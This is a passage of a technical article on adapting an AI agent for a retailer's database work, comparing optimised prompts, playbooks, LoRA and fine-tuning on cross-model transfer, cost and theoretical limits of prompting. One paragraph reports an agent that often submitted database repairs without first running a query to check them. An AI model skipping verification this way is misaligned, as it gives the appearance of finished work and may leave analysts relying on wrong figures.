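The gap depends heavily on which closed model the retailer would otherwise use, since DeepSeek's model beat Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which wrote over 900 tokens per move, solved 55.4% of the chess puzzles. Optimised prompts didn't close the gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved at most 16.3% with a prompt made for it, while Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite reached 33.9%. Training might do more, though Lesort and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning on chess puzzles levelled off at 25% to 30%. That work used its own puzzles, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Chess is also very different from SQL, and most of the models in the study were inexpensive.

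For the cents convention, the closed model is the obvious choice because one line of text is enough. The case for the open model is stronger when the retailer has thousands of graded repairs to train on or needs the same agent to keep working for years.

### What is left when the model goes

A company can retire a closed model at short notice. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic announced the end of Claude Sonnet 4 on 14 April 2026 and retired it on 15 June. Most of its recent notice periods were about as long. Amazon, by contrast, guarantees that a model launched before September 2026 will stay on Bedrock for at least 12 months, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Nobody can withdraw open weights that the retailer has already downloaded.

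When a provider shuts down a tuned model, the customer loses it, because the customer never had the weights. Text is easier to save because the customer can copy it. OpenAI closed its store for reusable prompts on 30 November 2026 and advised customers to move the text into their own code.

Even an adapter that the retailer keeps in its own files usually won't work with a new model. A LoRA adapter for matrices 4,096 numbers wide won't load into a model whose matrices are 5,120 wide. If the sizes match, adding the adapter will probably still be useless or harmful, because it was trained to fit a different model's weights. It may work on a lightly retrained version of the original model, whose weights have barely changed.

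The example repairs and the grader used to train the adapter last longer than the adapter itself. The retailer can use them to train a new adapter for its next model, if it has access to one it can train. A scorer that reads text can also remain useful after the agent's model is replaced, as Zainullina and colleagues' results with GPT-4o suggest.

### Moving advice to another model

Trained advisors have transferred well so far. Asawa and colleagues trained theirs with inexpensive models and then used them, with no further training, to advise others:

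| Task | Trained with | Moved to | Without advisor | With advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations, % correct | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | 85.6 |
| Kalamang translation, score | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Kalamang translation, score | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| Reviews of a preferred length, reward | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Bug fixing, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |

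The advisors helped even when the new model came from another company. On taxes, the new model gained 18 points, compared with 12 for the original, though the test was small. On translation, GPT-5 gained far less than GPT-4o mini had, apparently because the advisor could add little that GPT-5 lacked.

Some of the advice was specific to the original model. The review advisor scored 0.94 with GPT-4o mini and 0.84 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that an advisor generally helps most with the model it trained on. But most of the advice, such as a word count, was useful to any model that could follow it.

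### Moving an optimised prompt

Results for optimised prompts are more mixed. Lesort and colleagues took the best chess prompt from each of seven models and tried it on the others. Of 49 combinations, 31 did better than the receiving model's original prompt, 16 did worse and two made no difference. The prompts were chosen using scores on the same puzzles, which may slightly inflate the results.

The prompt from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its original model but made five of the seven other models worse. The prompt that transferred best came from Jev 1.13, a weak system that can only choose from a list of legal moves. That prompt improved all seven other models and raised DeepSeek V4 Pro to 17.6%, above the best average from any optimiser run on DeepSeek itself. So a good result on the original model is a poor guide to how well a prompt will work on other models.

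Chlenski and colleagues found less transfer. They optimised system prompts for eleven models on a test of whether one statement follows from another, then gave each model the prompts made for the others. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. They also measured how each prompt shifted a model's confidence in its answers. Across pairs of models, the shift in one explained only about 9% of the variation in the other. The figure was about the same for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although those two models gave very similar answers. A prompt may therefore not keep its effect after an upgrade, even to another model from the same company.

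The worst failure to transfer a prompt between models was in grammar correction. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a prompt optimised on Qwen3-8B raised that model's score from 50.7 to 52.3, while one optimised on Gemini reduced it to 23.6. Each of the four models tested did best with the prompt optimised on it. In *APO-DD* (2026), where the task was to sort interleaved chat messages into separate conversations, one set of prompts transferred from Qwen3.5-9B to Gemma-4-12B, but another mostly did worse on Gemma than the starting prompt.

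Prompts transferred better in other tests, but these also show that prompts partly fit the model they were optimised on. Prompts that *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) optimised on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 too, though by less, and a few made results worse. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) took prompts optimised on three models that read images and tested them on a fourth, Qwen3.5-4B. The transferred prompts scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a prompt that a rival method had optimised on Qwen3.5-4B itself. They scored at most 73.1, however, while the paper's own method reached 75.0 when run directly on that model.

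An optimised prompt probably mixes facts about the task with corrections for one model's tendencies. GEPA revises prompts in response to one model's failures, and a different model may not fail in the same way. Very short prompts may also depend more on how one model interprets them. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut worked examples down to the minimum a model needed and found that most still worked on other models, but the most heavily compressed ones transferred less well.

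The claim that text survives a change of model is therefore true only in a limited sense. The retailer can give its old prompt to any new model, which it can't do with an adapter, but the prompt may no longer help. The line about electronics prices should be useful to any capable model because it describes the database. An instruction to return only the query, without commentary, may have been written because the old model kept adding explanations, and it might make a new model leave out a useful check.

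OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models before switching. The retailer could use its validation tasks for this and compare the old prompt with the plain starting prompt on the new model. If the old prompt scores lower, the retailer can run GEPA again starting from that prompt. The new search can keep the facts about the database and use the new model's failures to identify which corrections to drop.

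## What each method costs

Adapting an agent has four costs: the rollouts the method learns from, the computation that turns them into new text or weights, the extra cost of every later call to the model, and upkeep. The upkeep arises when a provider retires a model and the retailer has to pay to rerun GEPA or train a new adapter.

| Method | Rollouts to learn from | Computing the update | Extra cost per call | Upkeep |
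|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised prompt | Hundreds or thousands, mostly for validation | Calls to a reflecting model | The prompt's tokens | Rerun the search for a new model |
| Playbook | Often none beyond normal work | A few model calls after each task | The playbook's tokens, which grow | Edit the bullets |
| Context writer run on every input | Several per training task | Training a small model | Running the writer, plus its advice | Retrain the writer if the task changes |
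| LoRA | Demonstrations, or groups of rollouts | Training through the whole model | No added tokens, but hosting | Retrain for a new task or model |
| Full fine-tuning | The same as LoRA | About half as much computation again, and far more memory | No added tokens, but a separate copy of the model | Retrain for a new task or model |
| Best-of-n selection | Scored rollouts to train the scorer | Training the scorer | n − 1 further attempts, plus scoring | Retrain the scorer if the task changes |

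### Rollouts and training

Suppose the retailer's agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and schema and makes 20 model calls per task, each of which writes 200 tokens and retrieves 500 from the database. With GPT-6.2 Sol, a mid-priced OpenAI model, one task costs about 11 cents. A GEPA search with 1,500 rollouts would cost about $160, plus the calls to the reflecting model. Training an advisor with GRPO on 1,000 tasks, with eight pieces of advice for each, would take 8,000 rollouts and cost about $860, plus the cost of training the advisor itself. GEPA usually needs far fewer rollouts than GRPO, which is probably the main reason a good prompt costs less to produce than new weights.

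Some rollouts add no cost because the agent would have made them anyway. ACE can learn from the day's ordinary repairs, so the retailer pays only for the Reflector and the Curator. The same log of repairs can also serve as supervised training data, so a comparison is misleading if it includes the cost of rollouts for one method but not the other.

A LoRA update needs about two-thirds of the computation of a full fine-tuning update. For each token, full fine-tuning takes about two arithmetic operations per weight to run the model forwards, two more to carry the gradient back through the layers, and another two to work out how each weight should change. LoRA skips nearly all of this last step. It saves more on memory. With the common Adam optimiser, full fine-tuning needs roughly 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. LoRA can hold the frozen weights at two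 bytes each, which takes 16 gigabytes, and needs the full 16 bytes only for the adapter's own parameters.

Providers that tune a model for a customer charge by the token or by the hour. OpenAI charges its remaining tuning customers $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1. At that rate, if each of the 2,178 repairs that Li and colleagues trained on came to 5,000 tokens, one training pass would cost about $270 and three would cost about $820. For reinforcement learning on o4-mini, OpenAI charges $100 an hour. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues give multi-day training as one reason tuning is a poor fit for rapidly changing projects.

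### The break-even number of calls

With enough calls, the cost of processing a long prompt overtakes the cost of training. Let T be the cost of training and G the cost of generating the text. If the text adds k tokens to each call and each token costs p, the two methods have cost the same after N calls when

G + N × k × p = T

and therefore

N = (T − G) / (k × p)

Suppose training costs $2,000, generating a playbook costs $200, and the playbook adds 10,000 tokens to each call. At $5 per million tokens, the playbook adds 5 cents per call, so its total cost exceeds that of training after 36,000 calls. Many providers give a large discount on text that the model has processed recently. At a discounted price of $0.50 per million, the break-even point is 360,000 calls.

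Current prices move it further. The table uses the same $1,800 difference and 10,000 tokens, with late-2026 prices per million input tokens. The prices come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Pricing* and two listings on a price-comparison site, *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

| Model | Cached price | Full price | Break-even, cached | Break-even, full price |
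|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.40 | $8.00 | 450,000 calls | 22,500 calls |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.20 | $4.00 | 900,000 | 45,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.10 | $2.00 | 1,800,000 | 90,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.10 | $1.00 | 1,800,000 | 180,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.01 | $0.10 | 18,000,000 | 1,800,000 |

Customers can't tune any of these models, so the realistic alternative is to train a different model that does the job equally well.

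The formula also assumes that the text does not change the length of the model's output. Output on GPT-6.2 Sol costs $10 per million tokens, a hundred times the cached input price, so an extra 100 output tokens per call cost as much as 10,000 cached tokens of playbook. Optimised prompts often include instructions to trace every step and check the answer, which can lengthen the output.

### How prompt caching works

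Prompt caching saves the keys and values that the model computes as it reads its context. If the next request begins with exactly the same tokens, the model can load the saved keys and values and start computing at the first new token.

Caching text adds to the price of the first request. On its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to cache text for at least 30 minutes and 2.5 times to cache it for 12 hours. Later reads cost a tenth of the normal price on most of these models and a twentieth on GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra. With the 30-minute cache and the one-tenth read price, sending the same prefix in ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as sending it once uncached, instead of ten times as much. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal price to cache text for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour.

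The match has to be exact from the first token on. If a date at the top of the prompt changes, nothing after it will match, even if the other 10,000 tokens are the same. The retailer should put the stable instructions first, then the playbook, then the analyst's complaint and any advice written for that one task. The text must also be at least 1,024 tokens long on OpenAI's recent models.

Developers should check their bills to see whether caching is working. In *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports putting about 40,000 tokens of fixed text at the start of the prompt, as OpenAI advises, but getting no cache hits and paying ten times the expected price for that text. A reply explains that GPT-5.6, unlike earlier models, requires a paid cache write for each length of prefix that a customer wants to reuse.

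Very long contexts can also cost more per token. OpenAI doubles the input price on GPT-6 Astra when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. A harness that replays whole attempts could reach that length, but a playbook rarely would. Anthropic's recent models have no such surcharge.

### Twenty calls and a changing playbook

A 20-call task pays for the playbook 20 times. With GPT-6.2 Sol and the same 10,000-token playbook, the cost depends on the state of the cache:

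| State of the cache | Playbook's cost per task | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Still holds the playbook from an earlier task | 2.0 cents | 90,000 tasks |
| First call writes it, 19 calls read it | 4.4 cents | about 41,000 tasks |
| No caching | 40 cents | 4,500 tasks |

If ACE updates the playbook after every task, the next task starts with text that isn't in the cache. For the 20-call agent, this only roughly doubles the playbook's cost, from 2.0 to 4.4 cents per task, because the 19 calls after the first can read the new version from the cache. For a system that makes one call per task, the cost rises from 0.1 to 2 cents, which lowers the break-even point from 1.8 million calls to 90,000.

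A developer can avoid much of this by adding new bullets at the end and marking a cache breakpoint before them, so the older bullets still match the cache. Editing a bullet near the top makes everything after it more expensive on the next call. Changing one of ACE's "helpful" or "harmful" counters has the same effect if the harness includes them in the text the agent reads. Keeping the counters in a separate file and applying the edits once a day would be cheaper, but the agent would repeat some mistakes until the next update.

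Best-of-n selection costs far more per task. Making five attempts at the retailer's task instead of one would add about 43 cents, before the cost of scoring them. Daruki, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measure tokens and tool calls together in *Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling* because parallel attempts also repeat tool calls. Queries to the retailer's own database may cost almost nothing, but OpenAI charges a cent for each web search, so five attempts by a research agent that makes ten searches per attempt would add up to 50 cents in search fees. In the bug-fixing test by Zainullina and colleagues, GPT-4o solved about one and a half times as many problems for five times the spending.

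### When a longer context pays for itself

A playbook can also save money by shortening the agent's attempts. The last few calls in the retailer's 20-call task cost about half a cent each, because each rereads the transcript, adds new text to the cache and writes output. If the cache already holds the playbook, its 10,000 tokens add 0.1 cents per call, so eliminating four of the 20 calls saves more than the playbook costs. If the first call has to write the playbook to the cache, the playbook must eliminate about seven calls to save money.

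Shorter tasks leave less room for savings. In a five-call task, skipping one call just about offsets the expense of using a playbook that is already in the cache. If the agent has to write a new playbook, no possible saving on that task is enough.

Mirtaheri and colleagues found that attempts became shorter on all four sets of tasks when the agent had past attempts in its context. On the database repairs, however, it often saved a turn by submitting without running a query first. That shortcut is a poor saving for the retailer, because it avoids half a cent of computation but may leave an analyst working for an hour with the wrong figures.

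### What hosting adds

The break-even formula assumes that a trained model is free to run, but providers charge more for tuned models. OpenAI charges $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for a tuned GPT-4.1. Discounted rates in *OpenAI API Pricing* (2026), a third-party guide, imply that the untuned model costs $2 and $8. The guide's rates also imply that a tuned o4-mini costs about 3.6 times as much as the original, or 1.8 times if the customer agrees to share data with OpenAI.

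If δ is the adapted model's extra cost per call, the formula becomes

N = (T − G) / (k × p − δ)

Suppose a GPT-4.1 call has 5,000 uncached input tokens and 500 output tokens, not counting the playbook. Tuning adds 0.7 cents to the price of the call, while a cached 10,000-token playbook adds 0.5 cents. The tuned model is more expensive on every call, so it never recovers its training cost. If the playbook can't be cached, it adds 2 cents, and tuning pays for itself after about 138,000 calls.

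A company that trains an open model can host it on hardware rented by the hour. Suppose a suitable GPU costs $3 an hour, or about $2,200 a month. If the retailer's analysts send 500 tasks a day, hosting costs about 15 cents per task, which is more than the 11 cents a whole task costs with GPT-6.2 Sol. With ten times the traffic, the hosting cost would fall to 1.5 cents per task, provided one GPU could handle the load.

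Adapters are much cheaper to host than fully fine-tuned models because they can share a GPU. Serving software can keep one copy of the base model in memory and apply each customer's adapter to that customer's requests. A fully fine-tuned model must be loaded separately, and the customer usually pays for the GPU even when it is idle. Judging by Thinking Machines' figure for rank 1, a rank-32 LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 100 million parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the adapter takes up 200 megabytes and the model 16 gigabytes, so 80 adapters fit in the space of one more copy of the model.

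### When text stops being cheap

For a first deployment, text is usually the cheap way to adapt an agent. A team that sends ten tasks a day to GPT-6.2 Sol, paying to write the playbook to the cache each time, would take about 11 years to spend $1,800 on the playbook, and would have changed models many times by then.

The comparison is closer for the retailer, which runs 500 tasks a day. Training breaks even after 180 days against a stable, cached playbook, after about 80 days if the playbook changes after every task, and after nine days without caching. But each database migration may require the retailer to train the model again, which restarts the count, while correcting a few bullets in the playbook costs almost nothing by comparison. If migrations force retraining every three months, training never pays for itself against a stable playbook and barely does against one that changes after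 every task.

The slogan doesn't hold at high volume. At a million tasks a month, the same cached playbook would cost $20,000 a month, and training would pay for itself in under three days if hosting added no cost. The developer should first try a shorter playbook, since cutting it from 10,000 tokens to 2,000 would reduce its cost by four-fifths. If the agent needs most of those tokens, training is probably the better choice.

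Falling prices tend to favour text. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna fell from $1.00 to $0.20 per million tokens on 30 July 2026. Without caching, this raised the break-even point for the 10,000-token playbook from 180,000 calls to 900,000. A company that had already paid for training and expected to recover the money within a year might now need five years.

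### Accuracy for the time spent

These calculations leave out how well each method works. *Navigating the Cost-Performance Pareto Frontier of Test-Time LLM Agent Adaptation*, presented at ICLR 2026, plots accuracy against adaptation time to compare agents that adapt through their context or an external memory with agents fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. All the agents learn from feedback that a program can check, such as unit tests or a right-or-wrong signal, and the study limits how much data they get.

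Adaptation helped most when the model already had the knowledge a task required and could improve by reasoning better. It helped little when the agent had to learn new facts from the data. The retailer's case seems to be an exception, because its most useful lesson is a fact about cents. The feedback probably explains the difference. An agent can't learn what the code `K7` means from right-or-wrong feedback, however long it adapts, whereas the retailer's agent can look at the prices directly. Before paying for any method of adaptation, the retailer should check that the missing facts appear somewhere in the agent's rollouts.

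Elapsed time puts very different methods on one scale, but it can rank them differently than monetary cost does. A search that runs hundreds of rollouts in parallel may finish quickly and still be expensive. Adaptation time also excludes the cost of later calls, which is the biggest disadvantage of a long context.

### Sharing hardware with other users

Zhang, Yang and Bergemann (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning*, analyse what users should choose when they all compete for the same hardware. In their model, a user who adapts by method a with N examples has a total cost of

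E_a(N) + R_a × N × (p + h(R))

The first term is the error that remains after adaptation. R_a is the computation needed per example, which is higher for fine-tuning, and p is the price of a unit of computation. The waiting cost h(R) rises with R, the total computation users demand. Examples in the context can reduce error only in the parts of a task that the model's original training covered, while fine-tuning can reduce it in the other parts too.

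When all users have the same kind of task, they prefer fine-tuning with plenty of examples if p + h(R) is below a single threshold, and in-context learning if it is above. At the threshold, some choose each. If fine-tuning needs more computation, congestion can at first increase, because the users who keep fine-tuning each take up more of the hardware. Beyond a certain point, they switch to in-context learning and congestion falls.

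Zhang and colleagues tested their error formulas by training a 22-million-parameter GPT-2 on linear regression. As predicted, the error with in-context learning levelled off as the model received more examples, and the remaining error grew with the number of dimensions that the original training had left out. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning with 500 examples and worse with close to one. These results support the formulas in a very simple setting, but the experiment didn't test how users behave on a busy platform.

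In the model, offering fine-tuning alongside in-context learning also can't reduce a platform's maximum profit. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of 21 major AI companies offering both rose from 9.5% in 2021 to 71.4% in 2025. OpenAI's withdrawal from tuning in 2026 runs counter to that trend. The model leaves out the cost of running a tuning service, and that cost could explain why a company would drop one.

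The model's more serious omission for the retailer is the number of later calls. It counts each example once, whichever method the user chooses, but in practice an agent processes the examples in its context again on every call. By the rough count of operations above, three passes of full fine-tuning take as much computation as reading the same examples nine times. Without caching, in-context learning has therefore used more computation in total by the tenth call, so fine-tuning is better for a heavy user who wants to reduce congestion. The break-even points in dollars are thousands of times higher because training usually also needs new rollouts and far more examples than anyone would put in a prompt.

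## Which behaviours text can produce and which need new weights

Text is the cheaper way for the retailer to start, but it is only useful if it can produce the behaviour the retailer needs. A common view is that text can only draw out abilities a model gained in its original training, and that adding others requires changing the weights. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) gave this view a mathematical basis, which later proofs seem to contradict.

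### The elicitation claim

The claim that context only elicits existing abilities rests on three premises:

- A frozen model applies the same weights to every input, so text can change only what those weights operate on.
- Inside an attention layer, added text can't change how the model divides its attention among the task's own tokens, except by reducing all of it equally.
- Some tasks need a division of attention that the model never learned.

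If all three hold, text can select an ability or combine several, but it can't produce a task of that last kind.

Fixed weights don't by themselves rule out new behaviours. A computer can do something new after someone installs a program, even though its processor hasn't changed. Whether text can produce a particular behaviour therefore depends on how attention works and on what the task requires.

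Whether text only elicits existing abilities also depends on what "existing ability" means. If it means anything a model does under some prompt, no experiment could count against the claim. The claim is false for information, because a one-line note can tell a model what the retailer's code `K7` means even though its weights hold nothing about the code. The claim is worth testing for operations, where it means that text can't give a model an operation, such as sorting or counting, that it can't already carry out.

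### What a prefix does inside one attention layer

At each position in the text, an attention layer gives a score to every token that the position can read. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. For task tokens 1 to p with scores s_j and values v_j, the weights and the output are

a_j = exp(s_j) / Z, where Z = Σ_r exp(s_r)

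t = Σ_j a_j v_j

Now put one extra token in front, with score s₀ and value v₀. This can be a word of a prompt or a trained vector. Each task token's score depends only on that token and on the position reading it, so those scores stay the same. The extra token only adds a term to the denominator:

a′_j = exp(s_j) / (Z + exp(s₀))

Let λ = exp(s₀) / (Z + exp(s₀)), the share of attention that the extra token takes. Then

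a′_j = (1 − λ) a_j

t′ = λ v₀ + (1 − λ) t

Every task weight shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio between any two stays the same. The output moves from t towards v₀.

Suppose the retailer's agent is about to write a price, and the layer reads three words of the task with exp(s) equal to 6, 3 and 1. Add a prefix token with exp(s₀) = 10, so that λ = 0.5:

| | "price" | "electronics" | "review" | Prefix |
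|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attention | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |
| With the prefix | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| One possible result of fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | – |

If the agent makes a mistake because this layer attends to "price" twice as much as to "electronics", no prefix can correct that ratio within the layer, but fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that compute the attention scores.

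The prefix can still have a large effect on the output. If the three words have values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the original output is (0.6, 0.3). A prefix with value (0, 2) changes the output to (0.3, 1.15). The second component goes from half the size of the first to almost four times its size.

A one-token prefix always shifts the attention output in the direction v₀, and the task affects only the size of the shift. A prefix of n tokens can shift it in up to n independent directions. In practice, Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes received nearly the same pattern of attention whatever the input, so the direction of the shift varied little. The limit on directions also applies to ordinary prompts, since a trained prefix can reproduce the effect of any text.

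### Teaching a small model to sort backwards

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on very small transformers. They trained a model with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits into ascending order, then tried to teach it descending order:

| Model | Ascending | Descending |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91% | 0% |
| Fully fine-tuned on descending order | 0% | 85% |
| Prefix trained on descending order | 0% | 0% |

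The original model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first. Fine-tuning reversed this order, and the prefix could not.

A prefix worked very well when the model had already learned the task. Another small model learned four tasks at once: sorting numbers in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each number and adding two to each number. When nothing indicated which task to do, it did each about a quarter of the time. Trained prefixes raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%.

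The derivation covers these one-layer models, so a test on a 40-layer model was more informative. After training on the same four tasks, this model reached 93% with a ten-token prefix for a new task, sorting the numbers and then adding one. With a prefix for a second new task, replacing each number with how often it occurs in the list, it reached only 1%, even though a transformer with two layers and two heads can solve that task exactly.

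The failure fits the elicitation claim, because none of the original tasks involved counting. Training didn't find a prefix that works, though one might still exist. The small number of trainable values probably doesn't explain the failure, since Petrov and colleagues report that fine-tuning the same number of parameters can be enough to learn a new task.

### Why the limit weakens in deeper models

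Real models have dozens of layers, and each layer reads what the one below it wrote. If a prefix changes the first layer's outputs, it also changes the second layer's scores. To keep the algebra short, ignore everything between the two layers and let the prefix take the same share λ of attention at every position. Without a prefix, the second layer's score for position i reading position j is t_iᵀ H t_j, where H is a fixed matrix. With the prefix, it becomes

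λ² v₀ᵀHv₀ + λ(1 − λ) t_iᵀHv₀ + λ(1 − λ) v₀ᵀHt_j + (1 − λ)² t_iᵀHt_j

The first two terms are the same for every j, so they cancel when the layer turns scores into weights. The term v₀ᵀHt_j differs between tokens, so it can change their ranking. Suppose λ = 0.5, tokens A and B originally score 2 and 1, and v₀ᵀHt_j is 0 for A and 3 for B. Without the terms that cancel, A now scores 0.5 and B scores 1.0, so the layer attends more to B.

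Petrov and colleagues derive this effect themselves. They note that it is linear, in that the prefix raises or lowers each token's score according to that token's own vector, whereas fine-tuning can also change how pairs of tokens interact. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) restricts the result in the same way: the ratios are fixed only within one layer, compared with that layer on the same inputs.

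*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes substantially changed attention patterns in real language models, and that longer prefixes changed them more. The prefixes still performed badly. The paper suggests this is because each prefix vector has two conflicting functions, attracting attention and setting the direction in which the attention output shifts.

The premise about attention therefore holds for one layer but not for a whole model. We can still make the weaker claim that text has less control over a model's operations than training does.

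An agent can also work around a missing operation in ways the small sorting models could not. It can write intermediate steps, and each token it writes gives the network another pass over the problem. A model that can sort only in ascending order could follow an instruction to do that and then copy the list in reverse. The retailer's agent doesn't need to sort at all, because it can write `ORDER BY price DESC` to have the database do it.

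### A limit that doesn't depend on attention

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar limit through a different argument. A network trained on many different tasks comes to behave like a Bayesian predictor, which starts with a prior over those tasks and updates on whatever is in its context. Choosing a prompt therefore means choosing the evidence it updates on.

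Suppose that a network has seen only coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time. After any sequence of flips, its prediction is an average of the two:

P(heads) = 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w)

where w is the probability it gives to the 80% coin. A prompt full of heads brings w close to 1 and the prediction close to 80%. No prompt can bring the prediction to 95%, but further training can.

It is hard to know what a large language model's prior leaves out. The training data contain so many kinds of text that most business tasks are probably mixtures of familiar ones. Genewein and colleagues tested the theory on small networks, where the researcher chooses the training tasks and so knows which ones are missing.

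### Proofs that prompting can do anything

Several proofs appear to show the opposite. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function, and bounds the prefix length required. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that one finite-size transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt.

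The proof constructs a transformer for which every function has a prompt, whereas the retailer has a transformer that somebody else trained and needs it to compute one particular function. A transformer built to execute whatever program appears in its prompt is universal in the same way as a computer, but the proof does not show that training on web pages and code produces such a transformer. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, make the same point about several universality results, which use specially designed transformers or let the prompt consist of arbitrary vectors.

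Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show how little universality can involve. They took a one-layer attention network with random weights and no training at all, and proved that a suitable soft prompt makes it approximate any reasonably smooth function. The network imitates a classical method of estimation:

f(x) ≈ Σ_i K(x, x_i) y_i / Σ_i K(x, x_i)

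Here the x_i are stored inputs, the y_i are their answers, and K is large when x is close to x_i. The formula is a weighted average of the stored answers, which is what attention computes. In the earlier notation, the prefix gets nearly all the attention, and the input determines which part of the prefix gets most of it.

A random network has no abilities to elicit, so text-like input can in principle supply a whole function. But the prompt works as a lookup table, which has to be very large. A function with six inputs needs a million entries if the table stores ten values along each input. Petrov and colleagues had already objected to such constructions in 2023, arguing that anyone who has a table of the right answers doesn't need a learning algorithm. A survey, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), adds that the 2024 proof requires depth proportional to the sequence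 length, while a given model's depth is fixed.

### What changes when the prompt has to be text

A soft prompt can take infinitely many values, unlike text of a fixed length. Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens alone and got 24,426 different completions. When they varied a single vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences in a search that wasn't exhaustive.

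Yu and colleagues use this kind of counting to prove a theorem. With a vocabulary of T tokens, there are about T^m prompts of length m but T^L possible answers of length L. If the answer is much longer than the prompt, some answers have no prompt that produces them. They also prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer can reach a low loss on every possible set of answers with text prompts of reasonable length. Finding the best prompt is NP-hard, even for a single question, so there may be no practical way to find a good prompt even if one exists.

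Yu and colleagues also prove that, as a prompt grows, two questions of the same length that end in the same token eventually receive the same answer, because the question makes up too small a part of the context. They conclude that no scaling law exists for text prompts and advise keeping a prompt's length in proportion to the answer's.

That advice is probably too strict. The theorem shows that some length is too long for a given model, but it does not specify that length, and ACE's playbooks improved agents despite being longer than the advice would allow. A trained model can also concentrate its attention on the few bullets that matter.

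These results leave a wide gap between what some transformer could do with some prompt and what the retailer's model will do with a prompt that somebody can find. Only experiments on trained models can narrow it. The five cases below need progressively less information and more skill:

| Case | What the text supplies | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| An output format | A description of the format | Finish its work and write the answer that way |
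| A database convention | Electronics prices are in cents | Convert a number |
| A new fact | The fact | Reverse it or combine it with others |
| A language from a grammar book | Words and rules | Find the right ones and apply many at once |
| Chess | Very little that the model lacks | Calculate several moves ahead |

If the claim about operations is right, text should do well at the top of the table and badly at the bottom.

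### Formats and conventions

*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared an automatic search for a better harness, including its prompts, with training the model's weights. In one test, a small Qwen model answered questions by searching Wikipedia and had to mark its final answer with tags. The share of responses in the right format peaked at 99.98% with harness search and 97.07% with weight training. The new harness stressed the format in its prompt but also required an answer on the last turn, so text accounts for only part of the harness result.

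The same model could not learn an equally simple format in mathematics, where it had to put the final answer in a box. At first, nearly 96% of its responses hit the 8,192-token limit before reaching an answer. Harness search, which included shorter limits, fewer turns and a step to recover the answer, raised the share of responses with a boxed answer from zero to 0.63%. Weight training reduced the share that hit the token limit to 31%.

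The model needed the skill of solving a competition problem in fewer words, not to learn what a box was. Text helped with that skill only after a small weight update. A higher token limit might also have helped, and a larger model might not have had the problem.

Teaching a model to follow formats in general is harder than teaching it to follow one particular format. IFBench tests instructions such as "mention a word at least three times", using 58 constraints that don't appear in the training data. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's score from 36.9 to 38.6, while GRPO lowered it to 35.9. With 294 test questions, each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so neither method clearly affected performance.

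Text should easily get an agent to follow the database convention, because a capable model can already convert dollars to cents. MemRL, ACE and GEPA improved frozen agents on database tasks, which supports this.

A note has to overcome the model's habits. In the earlier example, the model favoured `50` over the correct number, `5000`, by 30 to 1. If the note multiplies the odds of `5000` by 1,000, the model favours `5000` by about 33 to 1. If the note multiplies them by only 10, the agent will usually still write `50`. A convention that contradicts a strong habit may therefore need a worked example as well as a rule.

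### A new fact and what follows from it

The note that `K7` marks returned orders supports two inferences. The first reverses the fact, going from returned orders to `K7`, because an analyst's question about returned orders needs a query containing `K7`. The second is a syllogism, which concludes that orders marked `K7` don't count towards revenue if returned orders don't.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) tests inferences of both kinds. The researchers built datasets of invented information, so that large pretrained models could not rely on their original training, and gave the models the same information either in the context or through fine-tuning. The models generalised more flexibly from information in the context than from fine-tuning.

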